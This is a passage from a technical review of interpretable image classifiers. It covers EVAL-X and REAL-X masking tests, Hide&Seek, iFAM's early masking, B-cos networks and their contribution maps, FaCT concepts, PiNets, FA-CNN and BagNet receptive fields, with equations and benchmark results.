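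They use this idea in EVAL-X and REAL-X. EVAL-X tests another method by training such a predictor separately and giving it the masks that the method's selector produced. REAL-X is itself a selector-predictor model. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector learns to choose the pixels that most help that predictor.

EVAL-X avoids the drawbacks of two simpler tests. The first runs the masked images through an ordinary classifier, which was not trained on images with gaps and may respond to them unpredictably. The second retrains a classifier on images masked by the selector, which solves that problem but lets the classifier learn the code.

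Jethani and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST. For each method, they chose the settings that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the ordinary network's. BASE-X is a control they built by training REAL-X's networks jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
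| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the score for answering 1 for every drawing. BASE-X partly encoded its answers by showing few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7. INVASE seems to have failed for another reason, since it showed much the same pixels whatever the digit was. A low score under EVAL-X therefore means that the visible pixels don't support the answer, but it doesn't prove that the choice of pixels encodes the answer.

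REAL-X also loses seven points, although its predictor learned from the same kind of random masks as EVAL-X's. Its selector may have found masks that exploit errors specific to its own predictor. Training the predictor separately stops it from adapting to the selector, but the selector still adapts to the predictor.

The problem also appeared when the methods selected blocks of pixels from chest X-rays to classify them as normal or showing an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Both EVAL-X accuracies are near the 50% expected from guessing, since the two classes were almost equally common. REAL-X did better under EVAL-X than the jointly trained methods.

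Jethani and colleagues then showed two radiologists the selections for 50 of the X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the visible blocks gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X had mostly selected the edges of the heart, which doctors use to measure its width. The radiologists clearly preferred REAL-X, but the rankings do not show how often they could have made the right diagnosis from the blocks alone.

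### Filling the gaps with random values

Ellinson and colleagues object that a predictor trained on random masks is poorly prepared for very sparse ones. In their experiments, REAL-X's predictions got worse quickly as *λ* rose and its masks showed fewer features. They think the predictor was probably receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on.

That explanation is more convincing for images than for the short lists of numbers they tested it on. With eleven features and a probability of one half, about 3% of random masks show two features or fewer. With 784 pixels, a random mask shows 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so training will almost never include one that shows fewer than 300, and a readable mask would often show far fewer than that. The objection applies to EVAL-X too, so its scores for sparse masks may be too low. L2X's score on MNIST is not in much doubt, because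 no predictor could identify most digits from the content of one pixel.

Their own method, Hide&Seek, trains the selector and predictor together but leaves no visible gaps. For each feature *j*, the selector outputs a weight *m*ⱼ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a mixture:

*z*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (1 − *m*ⱼ)*x̂*ⱼ

Here *x̂*ⱼ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. A weight of 1 keeps the real value, and a weight of 0 replaces it with this random but realistic one. The penalty uses the average weight instead of the number of visible features. Because the weights vary smoothly, training can adjust both networks directly, without the workarounds that INVASE and REAL-X need for all-or-nothing choices.

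Random values remove the code if the predictor can't distinguish them from real ones. Ellinson and colleagues prove that encoding is impossible in an idealised version, where every weight is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacements are drawn from the distribution of the hidden features conditional on the visible ones. But the method they run uses intermediate weights and draws each replacement independently of the other features, so a mixed example can contain combinations that never occur in real data.

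Hide&Seek still did well on artificial data. In the three datasets with a deciding number, it found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were wrong. REAL-X found 88% to 98%, with 4% to 15% wrong. Like REAL-X, Hide&Seek typically selected the deciding number in every example, and it did so at least 99.4% of the time even when all eleven features were strongly correlated. Training and testing took 5 seconds for Hide&Seek, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

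This depends largely on the timing of the penalty. Ellinson and colleagues start it at zero and increase it with the square of elapsed time, so that the predictor learns to classify before hiding features becomes worthwhile. When they increased it at a constant rate instead, the average share of relevant features found across six datasets fell from 98% to 78%.

Hide&Seek did worse on data with real correlations. Ellinson and colleagues also generated labels from the records of credit card customers, whose bills are similar from month to month. When the label depended on a deciding feature, 28% to 39% of Hide&Seek's selections were wrong, though it had the best overall score of the three methods compared. In a simpler case with no deciding feature, it found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them.

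Images are likely to be even harder. Ink in a handwritten digit forms continuous strokes, so independent random replacements would produce scattered specks that no real drawing contains. A predictor could learn to recognise the specks and work out which pixels the selector had hidden. The paper's only image test involves distinguishing 3s from 8s, and readers have to judge the result by eye. Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently highlighted the left side of the digit, where an 8 has two arcs that a 3 lacks, while INVASE and two post-hoc methods did not. Those arcs are close to the reason a person would give, but Ellinson and colleagues did not test these pictures for encoding.

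Hide&Seek reports a feature as important if its weight is above 0.5, but a feature with a weight of 0.4 still contributes 40% of its real value to the predictor's input. Showing only the important features therefore leaves out some of what the predictor used. Displaying every weight would be faithful, but for a photograph it would produce an image full of greys.

### Masking too late

All the methods so far hide parts of the input. Many image classifiers with built-in masks first compute features from the whole image and mask those instead. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, call this late masking. With *h* for the network that computes the features, *s* for the mask and ⊙ for multiplication place by place, the two arrangements are:

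late masking: *y* = *g*(*h*(*x*) ⊙ *s*)

early masking: *y* = *g*(*h*(*x* ⊙ *s*))

The displayed mask can look identical whether masking is early or late, but late masking leaves background information in the features. Late features have large receptive fields, so those at a duck's location already contain information about the lake around it. Multiplying the features at the lake's location by zero does not remove that information.

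iFAM, a system built by Aniraj and colleagues, masks the image early. Its first stage is a vision transformer that processes the whole photograph and assigns each patch to the background or to one of a few object parts. The only labels used in training are the photographs' classes, and additional loss terms encourage parts that are distinct and recur across classes. The first stage then merges the parts into one mask that either includes or excludes each patch.

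A second transformer classifies the photograph from the selected patches. In each layer, a patch collects information from the others in proportion to weights, which are computed from the exponentials of matching scores. iFAM adds −∞ to the score of every pair that includes a hidden patch. Since the exponential of −∞ is 0, no information passes between hidden and visible patches at any layer.

Waterbird200 measures how much background information reaches the classifier. Its test photographs show the same birds as CUB, a standard collection of 200 bird species, but on deliberately misleading backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy on both. The "supervised" masks come from a segmentation network trained on human labels, and PDiscoFormer is the part-finding method that iFAM's first stage is based on.

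| System | CUB | Waterbird200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer, no mask | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Supervised mask, late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Supervised mask, early | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| PDiscoFormer with 8 parts, late | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| iFAM with 8 parts, early | 90.4% | 86.2% |

The two supervised rows are the most informative because they differ mainly in where the model applies the mask. This makes little difference on ordinary backgrounds, but on misleading ones late masking scores 14 points lower, even though a person looking at the mask would see only the bird in both cases.

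Masking early mattered much more than making the mask strictly binary. With four parts, replacing iFAM's binary mask with a graded one lowered its accuracy on Waterbird200 only from 86.1% to 85.7%. The graded mask no longer guarantees that hidden patches have no influence, but the classifier apparently used little information from them.

### How a cue spreads through a network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced how information leaves its original location. They used pairs of images that were the same except for one misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird or an object beside a car. They ran both images through the same classifier. At a chosen layer, they took the features at the cue's location in the first image and replaced them with the features from the same location in the image without the cue:

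*h*′ = (1 − *M*) ⊙ *h*⁺ + *M* ⊙ *h*⁻

*M* is 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere. *h*⁺ holds the features from the image with the cue, and *h*⁻ holds those from the image without it. The remaining layers then computed a prediction from *h*′. Wang and Lu measured how much of the cue's effect on the logit this replacement removed. A score of 1 means the replacement worked as well as removing the cue from the image itself, and 0 means it changed nothing.

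In the early layers, replacing the local features removed most of the cue's effect on the decision. In later layers, the score dropped and stayed low in 86% to 93% of the image pairs, depending on the dataset and the network. The median drop came between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. After the drop, the cue's effect no longer depended mainly on the features at its original location. The best layer for a correction came before the drop in 83% to 91% of cases.

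This helps explain the results for late masking, because a mask on the last layer's features acts well after most cues have spread. Setting those features to zero is cruder than replacing them, so the experiment does not exactly reproduce late masking, but the obstacle is the same.

Another result from Wang and Lu seems to count against early masking. They compared editing the cue out of the image with applying a correction at a well-chosen internal layer. Accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs was 75.8% with no correction, 85.7% with edited images and 93.8% with the internal correction. Editing the images also left the predictions further from those for the image without the cue than the internal correction did.

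An ordinary image classifier has no memory from one image to the next, so it can't keep using a cue that is completely absent from its input. The more likely causes are traces left by the editing and the classifiers' lack of training on images edited this way. iFAM's second stage learns from masked photographs throughout training, which should reduce the problem. The result suggests that masking the input of an already trained classifier is an unreliable way to measure how useful the visible part is.

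### What iFAM's mask allows

The second stage can't use hidden patches, so users can correct the model by hiding more of them. Aniraj and colleagues tried this on photographs of cats and dogs in which most of the training cats were indoors. When iFAM learned eight parts, one of them covered indoor furnishings instead of animals. Removing that part from the mask, without retraining, raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%. Accuracy rose to 83.0% when they also removed patches that fitted their assigned part poorly. The same two corrections gained only about one percentage point in PDiscoFormer, in which the furnishings still influenced the other features because masking came late.

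A similar correction helped with X-rays of collapsed lungs. One part covered the middle of the chest, where collapsed lungs rarely appear but drainage tubes often do. The tubes treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect them instead of the collapse. Removing the part raised the score on the hardest group from 65.9 to 67.3 but lowered the average score from 92.1 to 90.6, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

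These repairs show that the visible patches affect the answer and that the hidden ones cannot affect it directly. They do not rule out that the mask itself encodes the answer. iFAM's first stage receives the entire photograph, and both stages train together, so the training pressure that produced the one-pixel code remains. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 8 bits, and the mask can carry one bit per patch, with more than a thousand patches at the resolution used for the bird photographs. The training terms for the parts make arbitrary masks less likely. When Aniraj and colleagues removed these terms and used a single part, which left a plain selector-predictor model, accuracy on Waterbird200 fell from 86.1% to 80.2%. But that experiment measured resistance to misleading backgrounds. One could test whether the mask's outline also gives away the species by running iFAM's masks through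 a predictor trained on random masks, as EVAL-X does.

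## B-cos networks: the model's weights shown as an image

Masking limits what a classifier can use, so a reader knows where to look. B-cos networks instead use the whole image and split each logit into a sum with one term per pixel, as the linear digit classifier did. A deep network has far more weights than that classifier, and most of them don't correspond to any pixel, but for a given image, all its layers can collapse into a single set of weights with the same shape as the image.

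### One matrix for each image

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once the image is fixed, ReLU only multiplies each number by 1 or 0. We can therefore write it as a matrix *D*(*x*) with ones and zeros on its diagonal, and a network with two layers of weights becomes

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂*D*(*x*)*W*₁*x* = *W*(*x*)*x*

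For MNIST, *W*(*x*) has ten rows of 784 numbers. Multiplying the row for 3 by the drawing, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives exactly the logit for 3. Unlike a linear classifier's weights, this row changes from drawing to drawing, because a different drawing sets different numbers to zero. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) call this property dynamic linearity in *B-cos GNNs*.

The equation holds only if the layers add no fixed offsets, called biases. With biases, the logit is *W*(*x*)*x* + *b*(*x*), and the second term can't be attributed to any individual pixel.

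In a ReLU network without biases, the row for 3 is also the derivative of the logit for 3 with respect to each pixel. The simplest post-hoc heatmap, multiplied by the drawing, therefore already accounts for the logit exactly. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) notes that such matrices summarise a network accurately but are generally not intuitive, and that they do poorly on quantitative tests of explanations. As in the linear digit classifier, neighbouring weights can offset each other with little effect on the logit, which can leave the weights looking speckled.

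Exactness is also easy to get. Write ‖*x*‖ for the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. For any network whose logits are zero when the input is all zeros, we can define

*W*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)*x*ᵀ / ‖*x*‖²

For any network, multiplying this matrix by *x* gives *f*(*x*). But each class's row is just a copy of the image scaled by that class's logit, so it would make a beautiful picture but wouldn't explain the network's output. An exact summary is therefore worth reading only if it comes from the network's own calculations and training has given its weights some meaning.

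### The B-cos unit

A unit in an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The result can be rewritten in terms of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

*w*ᵀ*x* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos(*x*, *w*)

The cosine is 1 if the weights and the input form the same pattern, apart from overall strength. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if one is the negative of the other. An ordinary unit can therefore produce a large output either because its weights match the input well or because they are large.

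Böhle and colleagues remove the second way. They divide the weights by their norm, which gives a list *ŵ* of norm 1, and raise the size of the cosine to a power *B* while keeping its sign:

B-cos(*x*; *w*) = ‖*x*‖ · |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|ᴮ · sgn(cos(*x*, *ŵ*))

Here sgn is +1 for a positive cosine and −1 for a negative one. The output cannot exceed the norm of the input, and equals it only when the weights point in the same direction as the input.

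With *B* = 2 and an input of norm 10, a cosine of 0.5 gives an output of 2.5, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 8.1. With *B* = 1, which is an ordinary linear unit with weights of norm 1, the outputs are 5 and 9. Squaring the cosine therefore halves the output for the poor match but reduces it by only a tenth for the good one. Higher powers reduce both outputs further, to 0.6 and 6.6 with *B* = 4.

Training then turns the weights towards the input patterns. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a high logit for the correct class and low logits for the others. Making the weights larger no longer helps, because only their direction matters. Each layer's outputs are limited in the same way, so a logit comes close to its maximum only if units throughout the network match their inputs.

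The paper illustrates the effect of *B* with two classification tasks in two dimensions. The points of the red class are in the same place in both tasks, but the points of the other class are not. With *B* = 1, the best weights for red differ greatly between the tasks, because they describe the boundary between the classes. With a large *B*, they point at the red cluster in both tasks. The linear digit classifier's weights also described boundaries, since its weights for 3 depended on which other digits 3 had to be distinguished from. Weights that point at the cluster for 3 should look more like a 3.

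### From layers to a picture

The product *ŵ*ᵀ*x* already contains one factor of the cosine, so the B-cos unit can also be written as

B-cos(*x*; *w*) = |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|ᴮ⁻¹ · *ŵ*ᵀ*x*

This is an ordinary weighted sum, except that the unit's weights shrink when they match the input poorly. Each layer is a matrix whose rows are these reduced weights, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives *W*(*x*).

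A network small enough to calculate by hand shows the collapse. Let the image have two pixels, 3 and 4, so that its norm is 5, and let *B* = 2. The first layer has two units. One has weights (0.6, 0.8), which match the image perfectly, so it outputs 5 and keeps its weights. The other has weights (1, 0). Its cosine is 0.6, so it outputs 1.8 and its weights fade to (0.6, 0). A final unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) receives 5 and 1.8. Its cosine is about 0.956, its output is 4.86, and its weights fade to about (0.765, 0.574). Multiplying through gives one weight per pixel:

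0.765 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.574 × (0.6, 0) ≈ (0.803, 0.612)

The first pixel contributes 0.803 × 3 ≈ 2.41 and the second 0.612 × 4 ≈ 2.45, which add up to the output of 4.86. These products, arranged as an image, are the contribution map. For a photograph, Böhle and colleagues add up each pixel's products across the colour channels.

Any bias would contribute to the logit without appearing in the map, so the B-cos layers have none. The loss does add a fixed offset to the logits, after *W*(*x*)*x* is computed. The first B-cos networks also had no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs, and no ReLU, which they did not need because a B-cos unit with *B* above 1 is already nonlinear. Most of them used MaxOut instead, in which each unit computes two B-cos outputs with different weights and passes on the larger. This made them much easier to train than networks with ReLU.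 For a given image, the choice of output in each unit is fixed, so the layers still combine into the single matrix *W*(*x*).

Böhle and colleagues give each pixel six numbers: red, green and blue, and 1 minus each of them. In the usual three-number coding, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and contributes zero whatever its weights, so a network would have trouble using darkness as evidence. Dark red (0.5, 0, 0) and bright red (1, 0, 0) also point in the same direction, so any weights match both equally well. With six numbers, black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the two reds point in different directions.

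Every colour has its own direction, so a row of *W*(*x*) can be translated back into colours and shown as an image of the evidence. Böhle and colleagues don't use the photograph to mask these images, and in their examples the object stands out in roughly its own colours. This image is separate from the contribution map, which shows how much each place added to the logit or subtracted from it.

Software computes the rows by running the network forwards once and backwards once, as it would for a derivative, but it treats the fading factors as constants. This requires no separate explanation model or repeated runs on altered copies of the image.

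### Accuracy, localisation and the choice of *B*

Böhle and colleagues first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network of nine B-cos layers, with no other nonlinear step and no normalisation, reached competitive accuracy. They then rebuilt four standard architectures (VGG-11, ResNet-34, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121) with B-cos units and trained them on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rebuilt networks were about as accurate as the ordinary versions. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the design to vision transformers.

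A good-looking picture is weak evidence, as the scaled copy of the image shows. The main quantitative check is therefore a localisation test. Researchers join photographs of different classes into a grid, run the classifier on the whole grid and compute the map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the photograph of that class. In a grid of nine, a map that spread its contributions evenly would score one ninth. The copy of the image would do little better, because it highlights the same places for every class. In Böhle and colleagues' quantitative tests, the networks' own maps scored better than the post-hoc methods compared, for all four architectures.

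The nine photographs usually contain quite different things, so the test checks whether a map highlights a dog rather than a bus, but not whether it highlights the right part of the dog.

The power *B* controls how strongly training pushes the weights to match their inputs. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, raising *B* improved this match and made the maps easier to read. But when *B* is high, a unit produces little output for any pattern that doesn't match its weights, which makes the network less flexible. Groß and colleagues describe *B* as a trade-off between interpretability and predictive flexibility, and a designer has to set it by experiment.

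An exact map can still contain artefacts. On chest X-rays, standard B-cos networks produced severe aliasing, regular patterns that arise when a network shrinks its feature maps by skipping positions. These patterns were part of the weights the network had applied, whereas in a post-hoc heatmap they might come from the heatmap method, so removing them required changing the network. Blurring the feature maps before shrinking them removed the artefacts and kept diagnostic performance strong.

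Training a large network from scratch is expensive, which made B-cos units hard to use in practice. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert networks that are already trained. Apart from the size of its weights, an ordinary linear unit is a B-cos unit with *B* = 1, so much of what the original network learned can carry over. Arya and colleagues change the units, deal with the biases and then continue training. According to *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the same idea to language models, converted networks give explanations as faithful and readable as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, with much less training. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, which most research groups could not afford to train from scratch.

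Other researchers have put B-cos units into image generators (*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, 2025) and into networks that process graphs. Groß and colleagues turned MNIST digits into graphs in which each node is a small patch of similar pixels with a brightness and a position. Their network's contributions add up exactly over nodes and features, but it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. Some maps show contributions in the empty corners of the image because the position coordinates are also inputs, so a patch without ink can still contribute to the answer.

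### The same sum, divided differently

A contribution map adds up to the logit, but a pixel with zero contribution can still affect the output. For example, the second unit from the small network has weights (1, 0) and outputs 1.8 for the image (3, 4). The map assigns all of this to the first pixel because the second has a weight of zero. But setting the second pixel to 0 makes the image point in the same direction as the weights, which raises the output to 3. The second pixel was therefore lowering the output by 1.2.

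This is because the second pixel changes how well the whole input matches the weights. That changes the fading factor, and therefore how much the first pixel counts, but the map treats the factor as fixed.

Another exact division of the same output shows the effect. If we take the true derivative of the unit, letting the fading factor vary, and multiply it by the image, the first pixel gets about 2.95 and the second about −1.15. These also add up to 1.8. Values calculated this way add up to the output for any B-cos unit, because doubling the input doubles the output. Both divisions are arithmetically correct, but the B-cos map shows the weights the unit applied, while the derivative shows how a small change to the image would affect the output.

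*SIC* (2025), which presents a classifier that compares images using B-cos networks, acknowledges that *W*(*x*) varies from one image to another. It argues that the explanations are faithful by treating the matrix as constant for the one image being explained.

In a deep network, this dependence extends across the photograph, because the weight that *W*(*x*) assigns to a pixel is a sum of products of factors from every layer, and the fading factors in the later layers depend on large regions. B-cos networks therefore lack locality of dependence, unlike BagNets, whose evidence at each place comes from one small patch. A user who wants to know whether the background affected a contribution has to change the background and run the network again.

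### Where, but not what

A contribution map can also show the right location without showing why it mattered. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a basketball game that a B-cos network labelled as volleyball. The maps for the two classes do not make clear why the network confused them. The network might be responding to a player's shirt as a shirt, as a patch of colour or as part of a human figure, and the map would look much the same in each case.

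FaCT adds named steps to the sum. At a chosen layer, it re-expresses the features of a trained B-cos network with a sparse autoencoder that has a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 learned concepts. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so the logits depend on the concepts alone. Two exact sums follow:

logit for a class = sum of the concepts' contributions

activation of a concept = sum of the pixels' contributions

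The second requires an autoencoder whose encoder has no biases. For the basketball picture, concepts that respond to balls, jerseys, shirts and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while one other concept supported only volleyball and another only basketball. Across the architectures and layers tested, the change reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 points compared with the original B-cos networks.

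Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether the contributions match real effects. They removed concepts one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and the logit and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other common measures of importance. This supports B-cos contributions, which the two-pixel example shows are not guaranteed to match real effects. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after they had removed only a few concepts. Those concepts belonged to a small set that contributed to every decision, so they explain little about why a particular image got its label.

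Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with units taken directly from B-cos networks. They used the features of a separate vision network to score how alike the image regions behind each concept's or unit's responses were. The concepts scored 0.37 and the units 0.09, where a random concept would score 0. Thirty-eight volunteers also rated the concepts as far easier to interpret than the units. Matching weights to inputs makes the final picture readable, but evidently not the steps in between.

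### PiNets

The B-cos network computes its prediction layer by layer, and the map appears only when someone multiplies the layers together afterwards. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, regard this as a defect. They want the model to produce the explanation first and then derive the prediction from it in one simple step, a condition they call immediate precedence.

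Their definition of a readable model is that its output can be written as

*y* = *g*(*π*, *z*)

where *z* is a set of features that people can interpret without ambiguity, *π* gives each feature a score, and *g* is a simple function such as a sum. If the model computes *π* and applies *g*, then *π* is an aligned explanation, because the prediction rests directly on it. The definition concerns the structure of the model and says nothing about its accuracy.

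PiNets, short for Pointwise-interpretable Networks, meet it as follows. An encoder turns the image into internal features. A decoder turns these into a map *π*(*x*) with one number per pixel. The network then multiplies the map by the image and adds everything up:

*y* = *a* + Σⱼ *π*ⱼ(*x*)*z*ⱼ

Lobet and Chiaromonte call the multiplication a second look because the image enters the calculation again in the last step. If *z* is the image itself, the equation has the same form as a B-cos logit. But here the network computes *π*(*x*) before *y*, so someone could edit the map and get a different answer. In a simpler version, the soft second look, the network only adds up the map's values.

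Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on artificial images with up to four grey shapes, each in its own quarter of the image. The task is to say whether any of the shapes is a triangle. They trained 30 networks of each type on 1,000 images and compared the maps with the true positions of the triangles.

One type had a badly chosen decoder. It classified the images accurately, but its maps looked random. This can happen because, once the encoder has found a triangle, the decoder only has to produce a map with a high total, and the total is the same wherever the high values are. The map can therefore encode the prediction without showing the triangle, even though it comes immediately before the output and its values are simply summed. Lobet and Chiaromonte compare this to the codes that Jethani and colleagues found in masks.

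A better decoder largely fixed the problem. It mirrored the encoder, building the map step by step from the encoder's features, and its maps marked the triangles even though training had used only yes-or-no labels. Multiplying by the image improved the maps further and made them more alike from one network to the next. Averaging ten PiNets did the same, and the result is still a single readable map because the average of several sums can itself be written as a sum. Adding the true triangle positions for 25 of the images during training helped most and made the maps close to perfect.

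Lobet and Chiaromonte compared PiNets with Grad-CAM, a popular post-hoc method that adds up a network's late feature maps, each weighted by how strongly it affects the logit. When they chose the best cut-off for turning each type of map into a yes-or-no mask, Grad-CAM did about as well as the improved PiNets that had seen no true positions. Choosing that cut-off requires knowing the right answers, which users rarely do. Without the best cut-off, even the PiNets with a soft second look tended to do better than Grad-CAM.

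They also multiplied each image by its own map and classified the result, similar to what Camburu proposed for selected words. Accuracy fell sharply for the networks with random-looking maps and fell least for the averaged ones.

Summing over a map makes most sense when the answer is itself an amount. In another experiment, a PiNet learned to predict from satellite images how many pixels showed water, how many showed dry land and how many were unusable. Its only training labels were these three totals. The network gave each pixel shares of the three categories that added up to 1, then summed each category's shares over all pixels to predict its total. Its water map overlapped with the experts' map by 0.256, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.332 for a network of the same design trained directly on the experts' maps. For dry land, the overlap was 0.819 for the PiNet and 0.814 for the other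 network. Totals are much easier to collect than hand-drawn maps, and here the map had to be roughly right for the totals to be right across many images.

PiNets are faithful by construction, but as in B-cos networks, the score at one location can depend on other parts of the image, because the encoder processes the whole image before the decoder assigns any scores. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a map that highlights a cat because there is a litter box nearby. The box gets no score, so the map looks ideal, and the reader can't tell that the network would miss the cat in a garden. They tried to reduce this problem by penalising maps that change when the network is given only the highlighted part, but they leave a full test to later work. So far, PiNets have classified only artificial shapes, and with ordinary photographs, a decoder has many more ways to reach the right total.

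### Feature maps that belong to a class

In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) try to keep a network's features in a fixed order from the first layer to the last. An ordinary layer mixes its features, so the fifth feature in one layer is usually unrelated to the fifth in the next. In their network, FA-CNN, each feature map belongs to one class throughout. For 100 classes, every layer has 600 maps, six for each class.

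The last step has no weights. The network averages each class's six final maps over all positions, then divides each average by the sum of the averages for all classes. Averaging the six maps at each position gives a picture whose mean brightness is the class's score before that division. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this picture is identical to the Grad-CAM heatmap for the class. Grad-CAM weights each map by its effect on the score, and here that effect is the same for all six of the class's maps and zero for the others. The heatmap, which is post hoc for other networks, is therefore part of this network's calculation.

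A second change keeps the order stable between layers. Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's output to its input so that features carry over. The added part can still be large enough to overwrite them. FA-CNN limits it:

*X*ₗ = ReLU((1 − 1/*l*)*X*ₗ₋₁ + (1/*l*) tanh(*F*(*X*ₗ₋₁)))

*X*ₗ holds the feature maps after layer *l*, *F* is the layer's calculation, and tanh maps its output to the range from −1 to 1. The tenth layer keeps nine tenths of the existing value and adds at most one tenth. This works like a running average that gives every layer equal weight. In a network of 24 layers, after suitable rescaling, no value can change by more than 1/24 from one layer to the next.

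The maps therefore change gradually, and a reader can follow the changes. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps for "stork" respond to the grass. After the ninth layer the response to the background fades, and from the twelfth onwards the maps closely match the final one, which is strongest on the head and upper leg.

These networks lose little accuracy. In the "minimal" runs below, Farvardin and Chapman left out momentum and weight decay, which are commonly used in training. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 consists of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

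| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | minimal | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Same layers, ordinary skips and last step | minimal | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18 | minimal | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| ResNet-18 | standard | 94.89% | 77.31% | 83.44% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 94.49% | 78.10% | 82.96% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, and there the constraints improved accuracy on all three collections. FA-CNN was still one to two points less accurate than the best conventionally trained ResNet.

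Unlike B-cos maps, FA-CNN's maps have no negative values, so they can show evidence for a class but not against it. In a photograph of a shipping crate with a rubbish bin beside it, two slower post-hoc methods, which cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes, marked some areas as counting against a class. When Farvardin and Chapman blanked out the least relevant fifth of the pixels or less, those methods did better than FA-CNN. They think this may be because the methods can identify evidence against the right class, and removing that evidence can raise accuracy. When they blanked out 40% to 60% of the pixels, FA-CNN did about as well.

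Keeping the features in order also does not tie them to a location in the image. By the last layer, a value at the stork's head has passed through 24 layers that each mix in neighbouring positions, with several rounds of downsampling in between. The limited skip connections do not prevent the spread of cues that Wang and Lu observed in other networks. The final map shows exactly how much each position added to the score for "stork", but part of the contribution shown at the head may have come from the grass.

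## BagNets: evidence from small patches only

BagNets largely avoid the mixing of neighbouring positions that lets the grass affect a score shown at a stork's head. Brendel and Bethge modified ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so that each of its features depends on only one small square of the image. In the largest version, the square is 33 pixels wide and covers about 2% of the area of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The network scores each square separately and averages the scores.

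A bag-of-words program classifies a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. Before deep networks replaced them, the most successful image classifiers did the same with small pieces of images, and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (the correct class was among the first five guesses). BagNets also ignore how the pieces are arranged, but they learn which features to extract from each piece.

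### Calculating a receptive field

A 3 by 3 convolution computes each output from a block of three by three neighbouring positions in the layer below. With a stride of 2, it computes an output only at every second position, so its outputs lie twice as far apart in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the receptive field from these two quantities:

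*r* = 1 + Σₗ (*k*ₗ − 1) × *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₗ₋₁

Here *k*ₗ is the width of the block that layer *l* uses, and *s*ₗ is the layer's stride. For example, a network might have three 3 by 3 convolutions, the second with stride 2. An output of the first layer depends on 1 + 2 = 3 pixels along each axis. The second layer's inputs are one pixel apart, so it adds 2 and the receptive field becomes 5. The third layer's inputs are two pixels apart because of the second layer's stride, so it adds 2 × 2 and the receptive field becomes 9.

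A 1 by 1 convolution (*k* = 1) does not enlarge the receptive field, however many a network stacks. It can still combine the features at its position in complicated ways. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 ones and reduced some strides.

BagNet-33 keeps five 3 by 3 convolutions, according to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses the network to help diagnose a muscle disease. One is near the start, and each of the four groups of layers after it begins with another. The first three groups use stride 2, so the receptive field grows from 3 pixels after the first convolution to 5, 9, 17 and 33 after the others. The smaller BagNet-9 and BagNet-17 keep only the first three and four of these convolutions, which caps their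 receptive fields at 9 and 17 pixels.

Brendel explains in *bag of local features models*, the notes to his published code, that the network takes the whole image as usual, and that limiting its receptive field is equivalent to splitting the image into patches. The patches overlap. In BagNet-33, each starts 8 pixels from the previous one, so there are nearly 600 of them.

### From patch scores to a decision

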